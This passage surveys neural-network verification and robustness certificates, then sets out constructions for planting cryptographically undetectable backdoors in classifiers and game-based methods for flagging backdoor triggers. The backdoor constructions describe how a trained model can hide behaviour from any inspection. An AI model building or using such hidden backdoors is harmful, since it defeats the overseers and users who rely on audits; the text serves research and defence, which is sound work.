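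NP-hardness concerns only the hardest networks, and programs can sometimes settle even networks that encode formulas, if the networks are small. In 2026, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification programs, included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Four programs settled all 100 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

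### Bounds that may be loose

One way to avoid the hardness is to use an incomplete verifier, which leaves some cases undecided. It computes an upper bound on how much an attacker could change the network's output. If a change of that size couldn't alter the answer, the network is robust at that input. Otherwise, the network may or may not be robust.

Suppose an attacker can choose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, anywhere between −1 and 1. The network has two neurons,

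$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),$$

and its answer changes if $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 2.5. The largest value the sum can actually reach is 2, so the network is robust.

The simplest method, interval bounds, passes a range through the network one neuron at a time. Both weighted sums lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and their sum is at most 4, which doesn't certify the network. The bound is loose because the method bounds each neuron separately, although both depend on $x_2$. They can't both equal 2, since $h_1=2$ requires $x_2=1$ and $h_2=2$ requires $x_2=-1$.

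Weng and colleagues keep track of this dependence by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines. For a weighted sum $s$ between −2 and 2, the upper line is $(s+2)/2$. Adding the upper lines for the two neurons gives

$$\frac{x_1+x_2+2}{2}+\frac{x_1-x_2+2}{2}=x_1+2\le 3.$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel, so the bound is tighter than 4 but still too loose for a threshold of 2.5. The method handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on one processor core. On small networks where the exact radius was known, the certified radius was a third to a half of it.

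Better ways of calculating the same kind of bound help little. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) unified many of these methods in one framework, which replaces each neuron with a convex region containing its possible input-output pairs. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bound the framework allows for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. Even this bound barely narrowed the gap between the radii that fast verifiers could certify and the smallest attacks that gradient methods could find. In the two-neuron example, the framework's best bound is 3.

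The barrier applies to this family of methods. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it by bounding each neuron more tightly, using the range of each input as well as the range of the inputs' weighted sum. In the example, $h_1$ can't exceed $1+x_2$ and $h_2$ can't exceed $1-x_2$, so their sum can't exceed 2, which certifies the network. But as the paper points out, finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than solving the original verification problem.

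Exact verifiers combine bounds with case splitting. Each neuron is either on and outputs its weighted sum, or off and outputs 0. The example has four cases, and in each one the network is linear and the sum is at most 2. With 300 neurons there could be $2^{300}$ cases, but bounds usually show that many neurons can't switch between on and off, or that a whole group of cases contains no adversarial example. The verifier splits only the cases that remain.

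### Certifying a majority vote

Randomized smoothing avoids the hardness results by changing the model. Cohen and colleagues start from any classifier $f$ and define a new one, $g$. The label $g$ gives to $x$ is the one $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every coordinate of $x$. They certify the robustness of $g$ and make no claim about the robustness of $f$.

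Suppose $f$ gives the label "panda" to a share $p>\tfrac12$ of noisy copies of $x$, and we want to know how far an attacker could move $x$ before "panda" loses its majority. Nothing else is known about $f$, so the proof has to cover the worst case, in which the region of "panda" inputs contains a share $p$ of the original copies and as few as possible of the copies after the move. This region consists of the points where the original noise is densest relative to the shifted noise. The ratio of these two densities depends only on a point's position along the direction of the move, so the worst region is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the move.

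In units of $\sigma$, the boundary lies at a distance of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. A move $\delta$ straight towards it shortens this distance by $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$, so "panda" keeps a share of at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is more than one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could turn one value in the picture from black to white with a change of size 1.

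In practice $p$ has to be estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and allowed a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Certifying one ImageNet picture this way took 110 seconds. Even if all the copies get the same label, 100,000 samples can certify a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$. A radius of $6\sigma$ would take about seven billion samples.

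The method makes no assumptions about the network's design, so it works for networks too large for other verifiers. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 had 67% standard accuracy, and 49% of test images were both correctly classified and certified. For a radius of 1 these figures were 57% and 37%, and for a radius of 3 they were 44% and 12%. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image.

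### Small changes to every pixel

Smoothing is much weaker against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A change of $r$ in each of $d$ coordinates has Euclidean length $r\sqrt d$, so the certificate covers it only if $r$ is below $R/\sqrt d$. For $R=1.16$, this limit is 0.021 on a CIFAR-10 image, or about five brightness steps. On an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, it is 0.003, less than one step.

For Gaussian noise, $R$ is the largest radius that can be proved from $p$ alone. Cohen and colleagues showed that for every change longer than $R$, some base classifier has the same $p$ at $x$ but loses its majority after the change. Certifying the common per-pixel ImageNet radius of 4/255 from $p=0.99$ would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6. At a standard deviation of 1, accuracy on unmodified images had already fallen to 44%.

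Other kinds of noise face a similar limit, which one can prove with Chebyshev's inequality. Let $m$ be the root-mean-square size of the noise per coordinate. Pick a pattern of plus and minus signs at random, and suppose the attacker moves each coordinate by $r$ in the direction its sign gives. Multiply the coordinates of any noisy copy's displacement from $x$ by these signs and add them up. The attack raises this sum by $rd$, while the noise typically contributes only about $m\sqrt d$. A base classifier that changes its label when the sum passes $rd/2$ can therefore nearly always tell attacked copies from the rest. For at least one pattern, its two error rates add up to at most

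$$\frac{4m^2}{r^2d}.$$

If $m$ is less than $r\sqrt d/20$, this is below 1%. The classifier then gives one label to more than 99% of the copies of $x$ and another to more than 99% of the attacked copies. No certificate based only on $p=0.99$ can rule out such a classifier, so the noise has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) mentions a line of negative results about smoothing.

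For photographs the limit is less severe than the formula suggests. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise, because a network can average it out over neighbouring pixels. If an image becomes four times as wide and four times as high, $\sqrt d$ grows fourfold and $R$ can too, in which case the certified change per pixel would stay the same. The argument above also does not cover certificates that use information about the base classifier beyond $p$.

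### What verifiers can handle

Deterministic verifiers can now settle most competition problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven programs on 25 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting on graphics processors. It won again in 2026 against twelve other programs, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

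The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them. "Disproved" means the program found a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
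| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ImageNet classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Progress on ACAS Xu, the oldest of these benchmarks, has been fast. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed an average of 2.7 hours to prove one property of an ACAS Xu network, and they ran out of time on four other networks. They also could not determine whether one network ever advises a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far above or below. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 problems in the benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds for each problem.

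A network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its 18 problems let the attacker change only a single pixel. The vision transformers have at most three layers, and the attacker can change each value by only 1/255, yet many of their problems remain unsettled, partly because the designers removed those that a simple verifier could prove. Large language models are also transformers, with billions of parameters.

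A network's training also affects how easy it is to verify. Another 2026 benchmark used CIFAR-10 networks trained to make certification easier. At the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, one of them had a standard accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison had a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%, though the latter only measures resistance to four attacks. Unfinished proofs explain little of the difference between the two models, since α,β-CROWN ran out of time on only 1.3% of test images. Most of the difference seems to come from the restrictions that make a network easy to verify.

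Verifiers can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, received 94 penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they have no similar check for a proof. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can verify. Rounding is another possible source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision.

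### What the certificate has to say

Every certificate needs a specification of the allowed inputs and what the outputs must satisfy. For photographs, the usual specification is that the label stays the same within a small radius of one picture. This leaves out all other pictures, so it can't rule out a backdoor triggered by inputs further away. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness at all inputs by comparing two copies of a network on neighbouring inputs, but succeeded only for small networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems about safety certificates for control systems over their entire range of states. These systems have two to six inputs.

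For language, the closest benchmark is safeNLP. One of its two networks detects questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other works on medical queries. The designers generated variants of each sentence that keep its meaning, used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those points. The verifier checks whether the small network gives every point in the box the right label. A proof covers every variant inside the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. A counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence. The proof also covers only how the network classifies the question, so the chatbot could still give a false or dangerous answer.

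Verifying an open-ended system such as an AI agent would require a specification of harm. Whether a piece of code or advice is harmful depends on what happens when someone uses it, and nobody knows how to express that as a condition on a network's outputs. Developers could train a second network to recognise harmful outputs and verify that the system never produces one that it flags. The proof would then rule out only the outputs that the second network flags, and that network may miss some harmful outputs and flag some harmless ones.

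## Backdoors that cannot be detected

The NP-hardness of certification concerns only worst-case networks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can produce hard cases that look like ordinary trained models. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but the company may have hidden a backdoor that would let it sell applicants advice on which details to change to guarantee a loan.

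### The formal definition

The definition uses three efficient algorithms, with labels +1 and −1:

- Train takes labelled examples and returns a classifier $h$.
- Backdoor takes labelled examples and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key $k$.
- Activate takes an input $x$ and the key, and returns an input $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ such that $\tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x)$.

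Activate has to work on every input in some set, ideally on all of them. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if every efficient test $T$ has only a negligible advantage:

$$\Big|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\Big|\le\mathrm{negl}(\ell).$$

The test outputs 1 when it flags a model as suspicious. A test that flags 50% of honest models and 60% of backdoored ones has an advantage of 0.1. The security parameter $\ell$ is roughly the length of the key, and "negligible" means eventually smaller than $1/\ell^c$ for every constant $c$. The tester receives a single model and has no honest copy to compare it with.

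Black-box undetectability applies to tests limited to querying the model and checking its outputs. White-box undetectability also applies to tests that use the architecture and every weight. Either kind implies that backdoored models are practically as accurate as honestly trained ones, because measuring accuracy on fresh examples requires only queries.

### Why queries do not reveal a signature

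*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple backdoor and its weaknesses. The model checks the least significant digits of its input for a password and, if it finds one, outputs whatever answer the input specifies. A tester who can only submit inputs will practically never find the password. But anyone who sees an input containing the password can copy it into other inputs, and anyone who reads the model can find the password there.

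Goldwasser and colleagues solved the copying problem by replacing the password with a digital signature. They treat each input as a message $w$, a desired answer $y$ and a string $\sigma$. The altered model contains the public key that checks signatures:

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}y&\text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The backdoor key is the secret signing key. Its holder can get any answer for any message by changing only the part of the input that holds $y$ and $\sigma$, which is at most 513 bits with a 512-bit signature.

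The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a test that distinguished them through queries would have to submit such an input. A forger could run the test, answer its queries with the original model, and check each query against the public key. The forger would find a valid signature with probability at least as large as the test's advantage. So if no efficient algorithm can forge signatures with more than negligible probability, no efficient test can have more than a negligible advantage.

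The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, and it covers every training method. Even someone who has both models and can read all their weights cannot find an input on which they differ. Seeing many triggered inputs also doesn't help anyone make a new one, because signature schemes withstand attackers who have collected many signed messages. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. Garg and colleagues had used signatures to keep attackers from altering inputs, but here the attacker holds the signing key.

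Someone who examines the weights can still see this backdoor, because the signature check is a separate circuit beside the original network. Goldwasser and colleagues did not claim to have hidden it.

### Why visible weights can still hide a direction

Their second construction hides the backdoor from testers who see everything, but it works only for particular training methods. The main one is random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The classifier is

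$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws the directions $g_i$ from a standard Gaussian and the offsets $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then trains only the weights $w_i$.

A dishonest trainer has a secret vector $s$ and uses directions for which $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers, such as 2.5 or −0.5. The expression inside each cosine counts turns around a circle, so adding $s$ to an input advances every feature by almost exactly an odd number of half-turns. For example, a feature at 0.1 turns has the value 0.81, and after another 2.5 turns it has the value −0.81. Every cosine changes sign, which reverses the sign of the weighted sum and flips the classifier's answer. This happens for any weights, including those produced by a training method designed for robustness.

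Directions of this kind lie on thin parallel sheets at right angles to $s$, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. Along any direction other than $s$, they look like ordinary Gaussian noise. In the basic construction $s$ has length $2\sqrt d$, so in 400 dimensions neighbouring sheets are 1/40 of a standard deviation apart. Projecting onto a direction slightly different from $s$ blurs the sheets together.

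Detecting the sheets is a variant of learning with errors that uses real numbers. In 2021, Joan Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solution would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce the problem of detecting the sheets to that of detecting the backdoor. If an efficient test could detect the backdoor, one could take directions of unknown origin, train a classifier on them and run the test on it to find out whether the directions lie on sheets. This would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problem, so no such test exists if that problem is hard for quantum computers.

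The reduction works for anything the tester sees that an efficient program can compute from the directions. The trainer can therefore reveal all the weights and the training data, and can even prove that the prescribed program ran on the prescribed data, because the trainer tampers only with the supposedly random numbers.

The theorem requires that the weighted sum not be too close to zero on the inputs the attacker wants to change, because the products $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ are only approximately half-integers. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key $s$ by subtracting one from the other.

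The construction can keep the change small by confining the key $s$ to $d^{1/c}$ of the $d$ coordinates, for any whole number $c$. The key then has length $2d^{1/(2c)}$. For an input of 3,072 numbers and $c=2$, it changes 55 coordinates and has a length of about 15. But the proof of undetectability then relies on the hardness of a lattice problem in only 55 dimensions, while deployed cryptography uses several hundred, so the theorem gives little assurance that a small key would stay hidden for inputs of this size.

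Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for networks with one layer of random ReLUs, where the weights vary slightly more along a secret sparse direction. Finding such a direction is the sparse PCA problem, which is hard if nobody can efficiently detect a group of mutually connected points planted in a random graph. The guarantee is weaker because, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), a test's advantage over guessing tends to zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

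### The argument against certification

If a training method always returns a robust classifier but admits an undetectable backdoor that works on every input, then there is a second classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can tell it from the robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness, and they apply the argument to any robust training method, including future ones.

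Undetectable backdoors limit robustness certificates much more than NP-hardness does. Suppose an efficient verifier never issues a false certificate. Given an ordinary input and the backdoor's radius, it cannot certify the backdoored model, because a change within that radius alters the model's answer. If it certified even 1% of inputs for honest models, it would distinguish them from backdoored ones with an advantage of 0.01. Where a white-box undetectable backdoor exists, such a verifier must therefore fail on practically every input of practically every honest model, even if those models are perfectly robust.

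But the argument needs white-box undetectability, because verifiers read the weights. The signature backdoor covers every training method, including future ones, but hides only from queries. It rules out certifying a supplied model through queries alone, while a verifier that reads weights could certify the honest model and fail on the altered one. (Randomized smoothing needs only queries, but it certifies a new classifier built from the supplied one.)

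Certification can also rule out some backdoors. For one CIFAR-10 network trained to make certification easier, α,β-CROWN certified 35.5% of test images at a radius of 8/255, so no backdoor key within that radius can change the network's answer on those images. A training method that reliably produces such networks cannot admit a white-box undetectable backdoor that works on every image at 8/255. A dishonest trainer could still use a larger change or target only the images that were not certified.

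Random Fourier features are the main case where the argument could apply in full, but the honest classifiers in that case are not robust. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports an observation by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn that an efficient attacker without the backdoor key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The key to the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 therefore gives its owner less power than an attacker without it already has.

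The classifier's formula suggests why. If an attacker moves an input by a distance of 1 in a random direction, each product $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. A change of 1 is a full period of the cosine, so each cosine's new value is practically unrelated to its old one. The weighted sum is then about as likely to be negative as positive, so roughly half of all such moves change the answer. The secret vector $s$ has length at least 2, so the owner of the key needs a larger change than someone who moves the input at random.

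An attack of this kind must also work on honestly trained classifiers, because otherwise it would be an efficient test for the backdoor. So at this radius there is no robust model that the backdoored one could be mistaken for. The construction does prove that, if the lattice assumption holds, a fully visible model can contain a secret that no efficient test reveals, but it doesn't give an example of a robust training method whose models nobody can certify.

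The theorems also concern a trainer who sets out to deceive. Honestly drawn directions would practically never line up on sheets by chance, so the theorems don't imply that ordinary training produces such backdoors. They don't address whether training can produce other hidden misbehaviour that nobody planned. The construction also requires a training method that keeps the random features fixed, whereas training for most networks adjusts all the weights after a random start. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

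Later versions cover more kinds of model. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that any training method can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, provided that honest trainers also apply indistinguishability obfuscation to their models before releasing them. This meets the conditions of the argument against certification, but only for deliberately scrambled networks, which few people would expect to certify anyway. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to trained image classifiers, including vision transformers, but its proof compares the backdoored model with the original weights plus random noise. Eggen and colleagues object that such noisy weights do not occur naturally. They conjecture, but have not proved, that their own backdoor in trained image classifiers is undetectable.

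### A backdoor hidden from unlimited computation

With unlimited computation, a tester could find the signing key or the secret vector $s$ by exhaustive search. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues presented a backdoor that no test can reliably detect, however much computation it uses. It applies to deep networks under three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the $n$ input numbers by a matrix $A$ of random Gaussian weights, which gives $m$ numbers, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. Training never changes this matrix.
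- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Their distortion $\beta$ is the largest factor by which they can stretch a distance, divided by the smallest.
- Inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in an image file.

Fixed random first layers are an established way to reduce the input's size, because they approximately preserve distances between data points. The second condition is harder to meet. An ordinary ReLU violates it by turning all negative numbers into 0, but a leaky ReLU, which multiplies them by a small factor such as 0.01, satisfies it.

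The key is a pattern $z$ of $n$ plus and minus ones for which $Az$ is almost zero. Since $A(x+z)=Ax+Az$, the network gives almost the same output for $x+z$ as for $x$, for every input $x$. This also holds for multiples of $z$, so adding $50z$ to an image changes every pixel by 50 brightness steps but leaves the output almost unchanged. Bogdanov and colleagues call such pairs invariance-based adversarial examples. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, they are distant inputs with nearly equal outputs.

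With $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, a random pattern typically changes each of the 100 numbers from the first layer by about 100. The probability that it changes a given number by less than $2\times10^{-28}$ is about $2^{-99}$, so the probability that it changes all 100 by less than that is about $2^{-9900}$. But there are $2^{10{,}000}$ patterns, so an honest matrix has on average about $2^{100}$ patterns that change all 100 numbers by less than $2\times10^{-28}$.

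A dishonest trainer first chooses a pattern $z$, then a random matrix that fits it. Compared with honest sampling, this changes each matrix's probability by a factor proportional to the number of patterns that fit it. If every matrix had the same number of suitable patterns, the backdoored matrices would have the honest distribution. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the number varies little from one matrix to another, so the two distributions nearly coincide.

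The total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any test can have in telling them apart, is at most on the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.1, and the proof gives an explicit bound of about 0.13. If honest and backdoored models are equally common, even a tester with unlimited computation can classify at most about 56.5% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

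Fitting the matrix to the pattern removes a little randomness, so an efficient test can do slightly better than guessing. The test adds up the squares of all one million weights in the first layer. The sum averages 1,000,000 for honest matrices and 999,900 for backdoored ones, but it typically varies by about 1,400 either way, so the test is right about 51.4% of the time. If a trainer supplied 5,000 models with independently drawn first layers, either all honest or all backdoored, the combined sums would give the right answer more than 99% of the time.

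### How much power the key gives

The criticism of the 2022 construction led Bogdanov and colleagues to measure what a key is worth. They define backdoor strength as a ratio. Its numerator is the smallest difference in output that an efficient attacker without the key can achieve between two distinct inputs. Its denominator is the largest difference in output between any $x$ and $x+z$. The backdoor gives its owner extra power only if the strength is above 1. They proved that it is at least on the order of

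$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta},$$

up to smaller factors. For $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, with those factors set to 1, this is $2^{100}/1000$, or about $10^{27}$, divided by the distortion $\beta$. The distortion can grow quickly with depth. With leaky ReLUs that multiply negative numbers by 0.01, each layer can increase it by a factor of 100, even if the weights add no distortion of their own. The guaranteed strength then stays above 1 for at most 13 layers.

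The proof that the 2026 backdoor is undetectable needs no unproved assumption. Only the backdoor's strength relies on the assumption that certain lattice problems are hard, which implies that nobody without the key can efficiently find such close pairs. If those problems were easy, the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features would lose its proof of undetectability. The 2026 backdoor would remain undetectable, but its key might give no advantage, because other people might be able to find equally good patterns.

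In small experiments with $n=100$ and $m$ between 10 and 30, the length of $Az$ was about $10^{-10}$ for the planted pattern and 0.03 or more for the best alternative that three other algorithms found. The undetectability theorem does not cover these backdoors, because the planted value was smaller than the theorem allows for matrices of this size. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests may still fail to detect them.

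They also trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, whose first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers. Here $n/m$ is only about 3, so the formulas guarantee neither a small total variation distance nor a strength above 1. Very strong backdoors also need unusually precise weights. In the example with $n=10{,}000$, the weights in each row must cancel to within $2\times10^{-28}$, which takes about 100 bits per weight. Rounding them to the common 32-bit format would change each sum by two or three millionths and reduce the strength from $10^{27}$ to tens of thousands, before dividing by $\beta$.

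This result differs in kind from the argument against certification. A tester with unlimited computation can check every possible pattern, so if even this tester usually misses a backdoor, the backdoor must exploit a flaw that honest models also have. In the numerical example, an honest matrix has about $2^{100}$ suitable patterns on average. The dishonest trainer knows one such pattern, but no one else can feasibly find one if the lattice assumptions hold.

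The key also doesn't interfere with the usual kind of certificate, because adding it leaves the output almost unchanged. It matters for the opposite kind of guarantee, such as a guarantee that a face-recognition system gives clearly different outputs for clearly different pictures. Even there its use is limited, because the key's owner can add one fixed pattern of static to any picture with almost no effect on the output, but can't use the key to make one person's face match another's. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could hide a stronger form of control in the same way.

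## Removing or flagging a backdoor without finding it

No one can tell from a model alone whether it contains an undetectable backdoor. But the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example does not strictly need to know. It could examine each loan application as it arrives and flag those that seem to trigger a backdoor, or it could process the supplied classifier in a way that disables any backdoor and does no harm if there is none.

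### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models flagging individual inputs as a game over a class of binary classifiers. Here $\varepsilon$ is a share of inputs, not a perturbation radius.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest classifier $f$ from the class.
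2. Chance draws an input $x^*$ from the distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier $f^*$ from the class. It must disagree with $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender can read the classifier's full description and draw more inputs from the distribution, and must say whether the given input is a trigger.

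A class is defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins at least that often against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time.

The defender cannot compare $f$ with $f^*$, so the game is winnable only if the two differ in some recognisable way. Drawing the trigger $x^*$ at random after the attacker has chosen $f$ ensures that they do. Suppose inputs are strings of 20 bits, and each classifier answers 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose $f$ after seeing $x^*$, $f$ could be the classifier that answers 1 on $x^*$, and $f^*$ could answer 1 on some other random string. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would receive a classifier that answers 1 on a random string, along with an input unrelated to that string, and could only guess.

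In the actual game, the attacker has to commit to $f$ before $x^*$ is chosen at random. $f$ almost certainly answers 0 on $x^*$, so $f^*$ has to answer 1 there. A defender who flags every input that gets the answer 1 loses only if $x^*$ happens to be $f$'s own special string, which has a probability of about one in a million.

The trigger in this game is an ordinary input, such as one particular applicant's file. Signature backdoors use triggers that practically never occur by chance, so a guarantee for random triggers does not cover them.

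### Relearning the classifier and taking a vote

For a defender with unlimited computation, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$ is the VC dimension of the class and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$.

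The defender wins by estimating what the honest classifier $f$ would have answered. It draws a batch of random inputs, labels them with the classifier it received, $f^*$, and uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input. Since $f^*$ disagrees with $f$ on so few inputs, a batch of moderate size probably contains none of them, in which case the prediction is the same as if $f$ had labeled the batch. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and flags the input if most predictions differ from the answer $f^*$ gives.

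If the VC dimension is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the proof uses batches of 200,000 inputs. A prediction can be wrong because the batch contains an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree, which happens with probability at most 20%. Even if the batch contains no such input, the prediction method, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994, errs on a random input with probability up to 0.5%.

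More votes make the first problem harmless, because the batches are independent. With 2,000 batches, the chance that at least a quarter of them contain a disagreement is below 0.005%. More votes do not solve the second problem, because some inputs may be hard to predict from any batch. But if the average error is 0.5%, at most 1% of inputs can have at least half their votes wrong, and at most 2% can have at least a quarter wrong. The defender therefore loses at most 1% of the time with the honest classifier and about 2% of the time with the backdoored one, and wins about 98.5% of games. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick a hard-to-predict input.

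No defender can win more than 99.95% of these games. The attacker takes 1,000 points that the class can label in every possible way, gives 999 of them a probability of one in a million each, and puts the rest of the probability on the last point. The honest classifier labels the 999 points at random, and the backdoored one flips only the label of the trigger. A random labelling with one label flipped is still a random labelling, so the defender can only guess when the trigger is one of the 999 points. That happens in about 0.1% of games, and the defender loses half of those on average.

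For large networks, the theorem covers only extremely rare triggers. With the proof's constants, the method beats guessing only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(30\,\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F))$. If a network design had a VC dimension of a billion, this threshold would be one input in 30 billion. The guarantee would then not cover a backdoor that affected one input in a billion, even though such a backdoor would be too rare for ordinary testing to find.

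Christiano and colleagues also give a method without relearning. The defender draws a random classifier $h$ from the neighbourhood of the received classifier $f'$, with probability proportional to

$$P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f'|},$$

where $|h-f'|$ is the share of inputs on which the two disagree and $P$ is a suitable starting distribution. The defender flags the input if $h$ and $f'$ disagree on it. Replacing $f$ by $f^*$ changes the probability of any $h$ by a factor of at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$, which is about 7.4 for $m=1/\varepsilon$. So if draws around the honest classifier rarely get $x^*$ wrong, draws around the backdoored one rarely do either. The guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues hope that approximations of this method will be cheaper in practice, because the defender needs a single draw and can start from the weights of the network received.

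### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can reach any desired confidence once $\varepsilon$ is below some inverse polynomial. Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can predict with the efficient learning algorithm.

An efficiently defendable class need not be efficiently learnable if programs can consult a random oracle, an idealised table of random bits too large to copy. Suppose each classifier has its own key and looks up its answers under that key. Nobody can learn such a classifier efficiently, because the entries for some inputs give no information about the others. But any two of these classifiers disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid $f^*$ to choose, and the defender wins by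 never flagging an input. In a less trivial version, each classifier may override the table at one input listed in its description. The attacker can then plant a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the given input is the listed one. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions could replace the oracle. They do not have a natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

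If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The proof uses a pseudorandom function $F_K$ whose key $K$ the attacker can "puncture" at an input. The punctured key still computes $F_K$ at every other input, but gives no usable information about the output bit at the punctured one.

The honest classifier $f$ is an obfuscated program that computes $F_K$. Once chance has drawn $x^*$, the attacker punctures the key there and builds $f^*$, an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and, for $x^*$ itself, the opposite of the correct bit. To see why no efficient defender can tell the two cases apart, imagine a third program with the punctured key and the correct bit:

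- It computes the same function as $f$, so obfuscation makes it indistinguishable from $f$.
- It differs from $f^*$ only in the stored bit. To someone who has only the punctured key, the correct bit looks random, and so does its opposite.

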